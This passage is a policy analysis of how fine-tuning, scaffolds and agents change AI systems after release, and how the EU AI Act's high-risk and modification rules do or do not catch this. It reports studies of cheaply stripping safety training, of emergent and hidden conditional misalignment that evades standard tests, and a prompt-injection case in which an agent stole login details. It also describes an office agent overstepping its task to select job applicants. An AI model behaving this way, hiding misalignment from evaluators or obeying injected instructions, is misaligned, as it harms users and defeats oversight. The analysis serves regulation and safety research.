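Removing a safeguard is much easier than adding an ability. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this finding and several deliberate attacks, including one by Lermen and colleagues that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. Another team removed protections from a closed model through its maker's own fine-tuning service, though the maker of a closed model can shut down such a service or inspect the data that customers submit.

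Fine-tuning can still remove safeguards from newer models. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text and found that safeguards added after the main training quickly stopped working. Models whose training data had been filtered to exclude dangerous knowledge were unaffected, presumably because harmless text cannot supply knowledge that a model never had. It therefore matters a lot whether a developer kept a model from learning an ability or only trained it not to show that ability.

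It is less clear how much safety a model loses in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured loss can depend on the choice of safety test and grader. Fine-tuned models sometimes respond to dangerous questions with incoherent text, which does not help an attacker but is hardly a working safeguard, and automated graders judge it unreliably.

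*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that were labelled as derivatives of four small open-weight models. The count excludes models that people modified privately or uploaded without the label. The types selected for study ranged from coding assistants to versions with their refusals deliberately removed.

Use-case regulation has trouble catching an accidental loss of safeguards because the product's purpose stays the same. The recruitment firm could weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning its ranking tool on old CVs, and never notice because its customers don't ask dangerous questions. This may do no harm in a narrow ranking tool, but it matters more if the firm later uses the same weights in an office agent that reads emails from strangers.

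### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that the training data didn't contain and the modifier didn't intend. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not labelled as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then praised Nazis and recommended poisoning a husband when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

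The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so less often, and the small GPT-4o mini did so only when the question asked for code. Researchers at Imperial College London later got rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported 27% to 35% for the same three subjects. These rates come from different questions and graders, so they can't all be ranked together.

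Costa and Vicente (2026) provide a better comparison across models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned four large models on the flawed code and, as a control, on secure code. Another model then graded the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After flawed code |
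|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on the flawed code seriously damaged all four models. Secure code also lowered the scores of the two open-weight Qwen models, which fits the older finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. But the Qwen models were fine-tuned through a different process from the GPT models, so the drop may have nothing to do with their open weights. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test after training on the flawed code, so a company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still worked would probably have missed the change.

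Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with incorrect advice in eight fields, including law, education and career development. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers. They identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o associated with a "toxic persona", and found that strengthening this pattern increased the misbehaviour while weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Narrow fine-tuning apparently strengthens a general persona that the model had already learned from its original training data.

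It is uncertain how often fine-tuning would cause broad misalignment by accident. Most of the training sets were artificial and consistently bad. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The usual test may also exaggerate the problem. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a LessWrong post, describes a small Qwen model that appeared misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless real-world datasets. Based on the model's answers, the post concludes that the standard method counts responses that are not really emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varies considerably between questions, and that the model's internal state before fine-tuning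 partly predicts where it will appear. Such predictions might eventually help makers warn customers in advance.

Wang and colleagues gave some early hope of a repair when they found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by flawed code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original code training.

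Mixing good examples into the training data had a similar result. When 90% of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. Even with 20% flawed code, the coding-format rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The experiments were small and artificial, but a mixture of mostly good data and some bad data is probably closer to what companies use than a wholly bad dataset. An outside inspector would have to know what was in the data to choose prompts that reveal the misalignment.

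### What the modifications cost

Nearly all of these changes took a tiny fraction of the work of building the original model. EU guidance uses that fraction to help decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a maker's legal duties. The table gives the size of the original training where the studies allow a direct comparison. The dollar figures for Evo 2 assume $4 per H100-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues used.

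| Study | Base model | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Seven-figure dollar budget assumed | Large gains in biology, little in hacking |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | Safety training undone |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.72 H100-hours (about $3) | Good prediction of a missing species with close relatives in the data |
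| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 28.9 H100-hours (about $116) | Prediction of mutation effects close to an unfiltered model |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 305 million tokens (0.06%) | Filtered knowledge mostly not restored |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 315 billion tokens | Up to 1.4 billion tokens (0.4%), $47 to $79 | Filtered ability almost fully restored |
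| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples | Misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions |

These prices cover only computing, not skilled labour, failed attempts or the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for published protein sequences but could be very high for secret or unpublished material. Still, the table suggests that the amount of compute is a poor guide to how serious a change is. The most expensive project added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, while removing a safeguard cost less than many phones do.

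### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

A failed attempt to modify a model proves only that a particular team failed with particular data and methods. Wallace and colleagues note that they used simple scaffolds, included no newly discovered flaws in real software in their hacking exercises, and did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Changing any of these might have increased the gains. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one form of fine-tuning and think cheaper attacks are plausible.

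Some of the results may overstate the practical danger. Few attackers have OpenAI's staff, software or money, so most may well achieve less with the same model than OpenAI did in its test. The biological studies mostly measured predictions and knowledge, and nobody has established how a given improvement on those tests affects the ability to cause harm.

A careful developer can therefore reasonably estimate what known methods would do to its model at the time of release, but it cannot predict the most that people will be able to do with it later. OpenAI's results describe what its own team achieved with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again with newer methods and better data, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

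## Do the EU's high-risk rules follow a system that changes after release?

Nobody can predict everything people will do with a finished model, so it matters whether the law covers what they do. The AI Act's high-risk rules can do so in two cases. An ordinary system becomes high-risk if someone gives it a purpose on the Act's list. A system that is already high-risk must go through its pre-sale assessment again if someone makes a big enough change to it.

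A gain in ability can trigger either rule only if the system already has a listed purpose or acquires one at the same time.

### How a system gets its purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Two identical programs can therefore have different intended purposes in law, and a program whose abilities have grown keeps its old purpose until somebody describes it differently.

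Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The recruitment entry covers analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, although the authorities can overrule them under Article 80.

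The exemption never applies to systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants will therefore rarely qualify. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a distributor, importer, deployer (the party that uses a system under its authority) or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of a system not classified as high-risk and the system becomes high-risk as a result. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. The current text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

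The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties. The original company stops being the provider of that system, though it must normally give its successor information and access.

The Act defines a system's purpose by the original provider's documents, yet a customer can modify that purpose, which is a little odd. The definition is easy to apply when the customer writes new documents, as a firm does when it launches its own product, but much harder to apply when the customer just starts using the system for something else.

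### What is a general-purpose product for?

Many chat products and agents are sold for almost any use, so their intended purpose is hard to state. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses (paragraph 12). The system would then be high-risk from the start. The rule would apply in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

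Under the draft, a disclaimer alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Suppose a vendor advertises an agent for "any office task" and publishes a video of it shortlisting job applicants, but the terms of service forbid using it for recruitment. The agent is high-risk because the vendor's marketing promotes the forbidden use. If the vendor withdrew the video and clearly excluded recruitment in its manual, contracts and advertising, the agent would probably not be high-risk.

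Paragraph 12 is one of the few places where a system's capabilities affect its tier. If a vendor adds a scaffold that lets its agent work through a thousand CVs overnight, recruitment becomes a more foreseeable use than it was for the original chat interface, and the vendor has a reason to review its classification. But if a customer adds the scaffold, the vendor's materials stay the same, and the vendor may never learn of the change.

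The paragraph is open to a decent legal objection. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside the intended purpose, and the draft repeats this distinction just before it makes foreseeability relevant to purpose. The Commission's best reply is that a provider who advertises a product for everything has said that it is for recruitment too. That is convincing for a product sold as universal, but less so when the provider has said very little. The guidelines will not be binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

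The paragraph also changes who is responsible. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not classified as high-risk. If a chat product is high-risk from the start, a customer who uses it on job applicants does not make it high-risk. The chat company would remain the provider, with most of the duties, and the customer would be a deployer, with fewer.

Chat companies can avoid this outcome fairly easily by excluding high-risk uses in all their documents. Under Article 25(2), a provider that clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one is also excused from helping a customer who makes that change anyway. The duties would then fall on the customer, who knows what the system is for but may have no way to test the underlying model. I expect most vendors of general-purpose products to at least consider this, since they would otherwise have to comply with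 the high-risk rules for every use they failed to exclude.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comment until 23 July. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would put too many systems in the high-risk tier, including general-purpose AI. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission has promised to take the comments into account and adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No newer version has appeared as of early December, so paragraph 12 may still be changed or dropped.

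### A recruiting tool, an office assistant and an agent

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the most useful worked examples. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, but the views are his own. The examples are hypothetical, and four of them start with the same general-purpose chat system, which its provider has not sold as high-risk.

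In one example, a company builds a recruiting tool on the chat system. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Article 25(1)(c) clearly applies, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

This is use-case regulation working as intended. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, building the tool is a recognisable event, and the company controls the tool. Once the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, the tool must be assessed before anyone uses it. Yet the company has barely changed what the technology can do, having only written a prompt and connected some software. The law applies because the purpose is new, and would apply equally if the tool were no more capable than the chat system.

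In Schnurr's next example, a company gives the chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. The HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment for Article 25(1)(c) to apply.

Part of the difficulty is that the provider's documents describe a general assistant, and the company has published no new ones. It is also debatable whether the staff are only using the assistant for preparatory work. A summary of one CV looks preparatory, but a table comparing twenty applicants looks a lot like evaluating candidates, and may well count as profiling. Even a summary can lead to someone being denied an interview if it leaves out an important qualification.

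Schnurr describes a similar problem at a university, where teachers use the system to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the students' work by hand. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. His warning seems right for a teacher who only drafts a sample answer. Under that threshold, an employer would also have to produce technical documentation for a product it didn't build if someone in HR used it to write a summary.

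With a high threshold, though, staff can drift into a high-risk use without any event that would make the company stop and check. The first CV summary is harmless, but a year later the comparison tables may effectively decide who gets an interview. An office policy on AI use would help show what the company intended, but this gives a company with something to hide a reason not to write one.

The hardest example is an agent that the provider builds by adding tools, planning and reasoning to the chat system, and that a customer connects to its internal systems. Schnurr points out that the agent may then do work that serves a high-risk purpose, even though no one deployed it for that purpose.

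Suppose an employee asks the office agent from earlier sections to clear a shared inbox and put any necessary meetings in the calendar. The inbox contains sixty job applications, the calendar has ten free slots, and the agent invites ten of the applicants. It has now selected candidates for interview, which is a listed use, although the vendor sold it and the employer bought it as an office helper, and the employee only wanted the inbox cleared and meetings scheduled.

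Article 25(1)(c) applies only if somebody has modified the system's purpose. Schnurr thinks it fits badly where the purpose "emerges from their own autonomous behaviour rather than from a deliberate deployment choice". General-purpose systems also lack an initial assessment that fixes an approved purpose, so there is nothing to compare the agent's behaviour with. In the inbox example, the high-risk use begins mid-task and ends a few seconds later. Even if the employer then becomes a provider, it can hardly complete a pre-market assessment before the invitations go out.

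### Should the agent's provider be responsible?

Under the reading in *Regulating AI Agents* and *Boiling the Frog*, the duty instead falls on the agent's provider. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines leads to the same result for an agent sold for general office work without a consistent exclusion of recruitment. Recruitment would then have been one of the agent's purposes from the start, so nobody would need to identify when its purpose changed.

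This has advantages because the provider can act before release, for example by making the agent stop and ask for permission when a task involves job applications. It can also test that behaviour once for all its customers, most of whom couldn't test it themselves.

The drawback is that a large number of agents would become high-risk. A provider would have to manage the risks of every listed use its agent could plausibly end up in, such as recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking, even for customers who only want to schedule meetings. Many providers would exclude those uses instead.

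It is much less clear what happens if the provider properly excludes recruitment in every document and the agent selects applicants anyway. The agent's documented purpose does not include recruitment, and no customer has deliberately changed it. The draft requires clear and coherent descriptions of any limits, but these don't prevent an agent from sorting CVs. Schnurr raises a related question about the opt-out in Article 25(2), since guidance has not yet settled what technical safeguards, if any, must support a provider's restriction.

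The provider-based reading is the better of the two for agents, but mainly if an exclusion has to work in practice. If wording alone is enough, this reading mostly benefits providers that draft their exclusions skillfully.

The draft is firmer about combined systems. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Hayes Solicitors, explains that providers cannot escape the high-risk tier by splitting a system into modules that look less risky individually. Classification depends on whether the overall system shapes the outcome.

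The same reasoning should apply to agents. If one agent extracts applicants' qualifications, another scores the applicants and a third books interviews with the highest scorers, the three together would be a recruitment system, even if each looks like a clerical tool. Companies should not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into separate agents. This reasoning does not settle who the provider is when a customer connects agents from different companies, and Schnurr regards the division of responsibility in such cases as an open question.

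### When does a high-risk system need a new assessment?

The other route applies to systems that are already high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For recruitment tools and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector.

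Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the current user keeps the modified system for itself. If a customer or other third party makes the change, Article 25(1)(b) makes that party the new provider.

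The definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For instance, a provider could plan for a ranking tool to adjust to recruiters' feedback, provided its accuracy stays within set limits.

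The concept comes from EU product law, where it applies to things like machinery. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on that law, treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions, which Schnurr sets out:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
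3. Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. When a product has changed substantially, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on the parts that the change didn't affect.

This approach works well for a factory press. If the owner fits a stronger motor, an engineer can see the motor and work out which guards need replacing. But a small change to a language model's prompt can alter behaviour throughout the system, and it may be difficult to tell which old test results still hold.

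### Fine-tuning, new tools and other changes

In Schnurr's main example of a substantial modification, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the original assessment anticipated all these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

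Most real changes will be less dramatic. The table lists arguments on both sides for several changes Schnurr discusses, mostly applied to the retailer's system.

| Change | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data is of the same kind, and the provider may have planned for it |
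| Fine-tuning on a different source of data | The system may behave differently for some applicants | Its performance may stay within the assessed limits |
| Adding outside tools or an agent scaffold | New functions and more autonomy can bring new risks | The initial assessment may have included them |
| Replacing the base model with a newer version | Accuracy may change significantly | The provider may have planned for upgrades |
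| Revising the system prompt (the standing instructions) | The new wording may unlock abilities | Many edits have little effect |
| Changing the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off | Different people get interviews | The vendor's own settings menu allows it |
| Using the system for all job roles | It affects more people, in jobs it wasn't assessed for | The function, data and listed use stay the same |

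No row has a general answer, because the test depends on a change's effect, not its type. This helps the rules catch capabilities gained downstream, since Article 3(23) can cover tools and scaffolds as well as fine-tuning. Schnurr includes all three among the changes that guidance should address.

Extra computing time is a harder case, and it is missing from his list. Under the Act's wording, it could be a substantial modification if it affects compliance. But few customers would suspect that increasing it with a slider in a settings menu could make them the provider of a high-risk system.

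A test based on effects also works only if someone measures the effects. The fine-tuning experiments on flawed code showed that a model can become broadly misaligned with no detectable loss on a general knowledge test. If the retailer retrained its system and checked only that it still produced sensible rankings, it could wrongly conclude, in good faith, that compliance was unaffected, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake.

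It is also hard to tell whether a change affects compliance until there is agreement on what compliance requires. The technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into something engineers can check are very late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

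Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor that assesses its tool only for shop jobs, with one base model, will often have to consider whether the tool needs reassessment. If it instead assesses the tool for all jobs and describes in advance how it will test and install new base models, it can make the same changes later as routine updates.

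A vendor that plans broadly, by committing to test each new base model for accuracy and bias and to reject any that fail, may protect applicants better than one that fills in new forms every year. The danger is a plan so vague that it covers any change. Since recruitment vendors assess themselves, no outsider would normally see the plan before the product goes on sale. Vendors also can't assess abilities that nobody has discovered yet, so a plan ought to set limits on measured performance as well as list permitted changes.

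The definition also helps decide when older high-risk systems lose their exemption, because under Recital 177 a significant design change means essentially the same as a substantial modification. But a system sold before the duties applied may never have had an initial conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes its provider foresaw. Providers have an incentive to launch before the duties apply and then update in small steps.

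### One update, four hospital systems

A change can also be harmless in the system that someone updates and harmful somewhere else. Schnurr illustrates this with a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each individually assessed:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A has rated as higher-risk.
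- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm limits for patients with a high rating from A, and looser ones for the rest to avoid constant false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's estimates of deterioration.

The vendor of A retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this one is probably not a substantial modification on its own. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with the old scores.

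Suppose C treats anyone who scores above 10% as high-risk, and an 80-year-old patient who would have scored 12% under the old version of A scores 8% under the new one. The new score may well be the better estimate. But C moves her to the looser alarm limits, which its vendor tested on patients who scored below 10% under the old version. If she deteriorates, the alarm may come later than it would have before the update. D could then receive a lower estimate of her risk and suggest an earlier discharge.

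No one has changed B, C or D, and the change to A was an improvement. Assessed separately, none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification under the Act's test, even though the combined system now behaves differently from the one the hospital's staff had come to rely on. If the authorities treated the four as a single system, the update to A could be a substantial modification of the whole. But the combined system would then need a provider, most likely the hospital, which connected the systems and may know very little about how any of them works.

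The example is invented, and a well-run hospital might notice that alarms had become less frequent. But the four systems in the example are fairly simple and have fixed connections. A group of agents that choose different tools to call each time would be much harder to check.

### Can the rules handle gradual drift?

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what a system does, sometimes without any single update that explains it. An agent that saves notes may handle the hundredth batch of applications differently from the first because its notes have changed. Its behaviour can also change when the outside tools it uses change, or when the maker of its base model updates that model remotely.

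In their study of agents under EU law, discussed earlier, Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If nobody can trace how an agent's behaviour has changed, nobody can show that it still matches the version that passed the assessment, or tell when a new assessment was due.

On that reading, the Act does catch drifting agents, because it bars them from high-risk uses until their providers can keep track of them. This seems defensible for recruitment or medicine. But it helps only if the agent counts as high-risk, so the office agent that occasionally does recruitment tasks could still drift without restriction.

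A more modest problem is that updates can accumulate, even when each is traceable and insignificant on its own. If every monthly update makes a ranking tool half a percentage point less accurate for older applicants, no single update looks serious, but the loss after a year is six points. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could consider periodic reassessments, in which the provider checks whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification.

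He is cautious about the idea because it would add to the compliance burden. He also warns more generally that providers may put off improving their systems if the rules treat too many updates as substantial. This argument is reasonable, since a delayed update may contain a safety fix, though companies that sell frequently updated software have an obvious interest in making it.

Schnurr doesn't estimate what the check would cost. Much of the work would be rerunning the original tests on the current version and comparing the results, and providers of high-risk systems already have to monitor performance after release. So the added cost looks tolerable for a large vendor with automated tests, but it could be considerable for a small company, or for a hospital that needs clinicians to judge the results.

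A check like this is probably worth having to catch gradual decline in a known product, but it would do much less to catch sudden gains in ability. If the check takes place every January and a customer connects the tool to a new agent scaffold in February, the new abilities could be in use for eleven months before the next check. Testing after certain events, such as a new base model or access to a new kind of tool, would reduce some of this delay but would require more frequent testing.

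### The missing guidelines

The Commission is supposed to answer many of these questions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* requires it to develop guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission announcement, lists the two sets separately and gives 2026 as the target for both. In a footnote to its May draft on classification, the Commission said it was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines. Neither set appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

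Schnurr wants the guidelines to include criteria for when a change affects compliance, a list of the technical and organisational changes to watch for, and examples of changes that do and don't count. The guidelines could borrow from EU guidance on medical devices, which has a flowchart for software changes. They could also borrow from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, where the test is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

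The cybersecurity approach seems more promising for AI, because providers assess what could now go wrong rather than which component has changed. They would have to consider what a new scaffold lets the system do, even if the scaffold is only a few dozen lines of code. But the system would still have a known provider and an assessed purpose. Schnurr also asks the Commission to explain how Article 25(1)(c) applies to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and the Commission could copy little from the medical and cybersecurity guidance to do so.

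## What happens when the danger matches no listed use?

The high-risk rules cover an office agent that starts doing recruitment work, though awkwardly, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list doesn't include breaking into computers or designing pathogens. A scaffold that makes a model far better at hacking can therefore leave the resulting system in the lowest risk tier, along with tools such as spelling checkers.

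Lists of uses miss such gains for two reasons. First, the high-risk tier depends mostly on the purpose a provider declares, and people who sell tools for breaking into networks are unlikely to register them in an EU database. Second, hacking skills also have honest uses. Google's Big Sleep looks for unknown software flaws so that developers can fix them, and a criminal would look for them in much the same way. Both Google and the criminal could truthfully describe their tools as software that finds security flaws.

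### Where would an attack fit in Annex III?

| Area in Annex III | Main uses on the list | Closest link to cyberattacks or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition | None |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for utilities, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Keeping a power grid safe, but not attacking it |
| Education | Admissions, marking | None |
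| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal | None |
| Essential services | Benefits, credit scoring, health insurance, emergency triage | Access to healthcare, but not laboratory work |
| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence or the risk of offending | Police who investigate an attack, but not the attacker |
| Migration and border control | Assessing travellers and asylum claims | None |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges, influencing elections | Influencing votes, but not breaking into voting systems |

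The listed use that looks most promising, critical infrastructure, covers only systems intended as safety components in managing and operating that infrastructure, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Software that could shut down a power station is therefore not on the list, although software that helps to run one safely is high-risk. Recital 55 also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so most defensive tools aren't covered either.

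No use listed in Annex III covers help with biological weapons. Under Annex I, an AI system that is a medical device or a laboratory diagnostic can be high-risk, but a model that designs DNA sequences is normally neither. The Act also exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research, and this exemption could cover many biological tools.

The election entry shows that legislators can list an activity people prefer to hide, since few providers would admit to building a system to sway votes. Whether the entry applies still depends on what the provider intends.

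AI systems whose uses the EU AI Act doesn't list fall into the lowest tier, which has no obligations. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the Act treats any risk in this residual category as acceptable. That is sensible for a spam filter, but a hacking agent gets the same treatment only because hacking isn't on the list.

### Foreseeable misuse

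Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems, AI or not. This definition suits agents quite well, since it could cover an office agent that another agent manipulates.

Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but it is less clear that they must also reduce them. Article 9(2)(d), on risk management measures, mentions only the risks identified for a system's intended use. However, Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible, so the duty to reduce risks is better read as covering misuse. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information.

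The bigger limitation is that Article 9 binds only the providers of high-risk systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, the recruitment firm will have to consider whether employers could misuse its ranking tool, for example to guess at applicants' health from gaps in their CVs. But Article 9 will not require the vendor of an ordinary coding agent to consider whether someone could use it to attack a hospital, however foreseeable that misuse is.

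The European Commission's draft guidelines could close part of this gap by accident. If broad marketing made an agent high-risk, its provider would have to manage all its foreseeable misuse, which plausibly includes hacking. But if the manual excluded the listed uses, such as evaluating job applications, the agent would no longer be high-risk and the provider would no longer have that duty. It makes little sense for a duty to guard against cyberattacks to depend on whether the manual excludes unrelated uses.

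The same problem affects agents that outsiders take over. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes attackers who run their own agents from attackers who hijack someone else's. In one example, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs. The ranking tool would therefore have to withstand hidden instructions in a CV, but the office agent would not have to unless it too counted as high-risk.

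### Do the prohibitions cover attacks?

Article 5 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It now bans ten practices, including building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately and predicting crimes solely from people's profiles. None of the bans mentions cyberattacks or weapons.

The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering such a danger. It applies to AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, declaring an innocent purpose is no defence. On this wording, the ban could well cover an agent that tricks employees into revealing their passwords, but not one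 that finds an unprotected server and breaks in without deceiving anybody.

The new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material expressly refer to a system's training, architecture and capabilities, and can apply even when the provider intended the system for something else. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. After release, providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

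Suppose a company releases an open-weight image generator that refuses to undress people, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it until it complies. The fine-tuning is probably a "significant technical modification", so the company has not broken the Act's ban if its original safeguards were adequate. If the hobbyist sells the modified version as a business, the ban applies to the hobbyist. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so if the hobbyist only uses the model at home, the Act probably does not apply and the matter is left to criminal law.

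These bans also show how far a list can fall behind actual use. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By then, systems that generate them were in widespread use, according to the Omnibus's recitals. Legislators were able to adopt the new bans by July partly because they were already negotiating amendments to the Act.

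A similar ban on hacking systems would be harder to write. Breaking into a computer is lawful if its owner has asked for a security test, and a provider often cannot tell from a request whether the owner has agreed. Deepfakes raise much the same problem. According to the recitals, a system intended to produce intimate images should be distributed in a way that lets the provider collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Providers of specialised hacking tools could likewise check that customers have permission to test a network. But these checks would slow down honest security firms, and an attacker could still use an ordinary coding agent.

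### The 2025 espionage campaign

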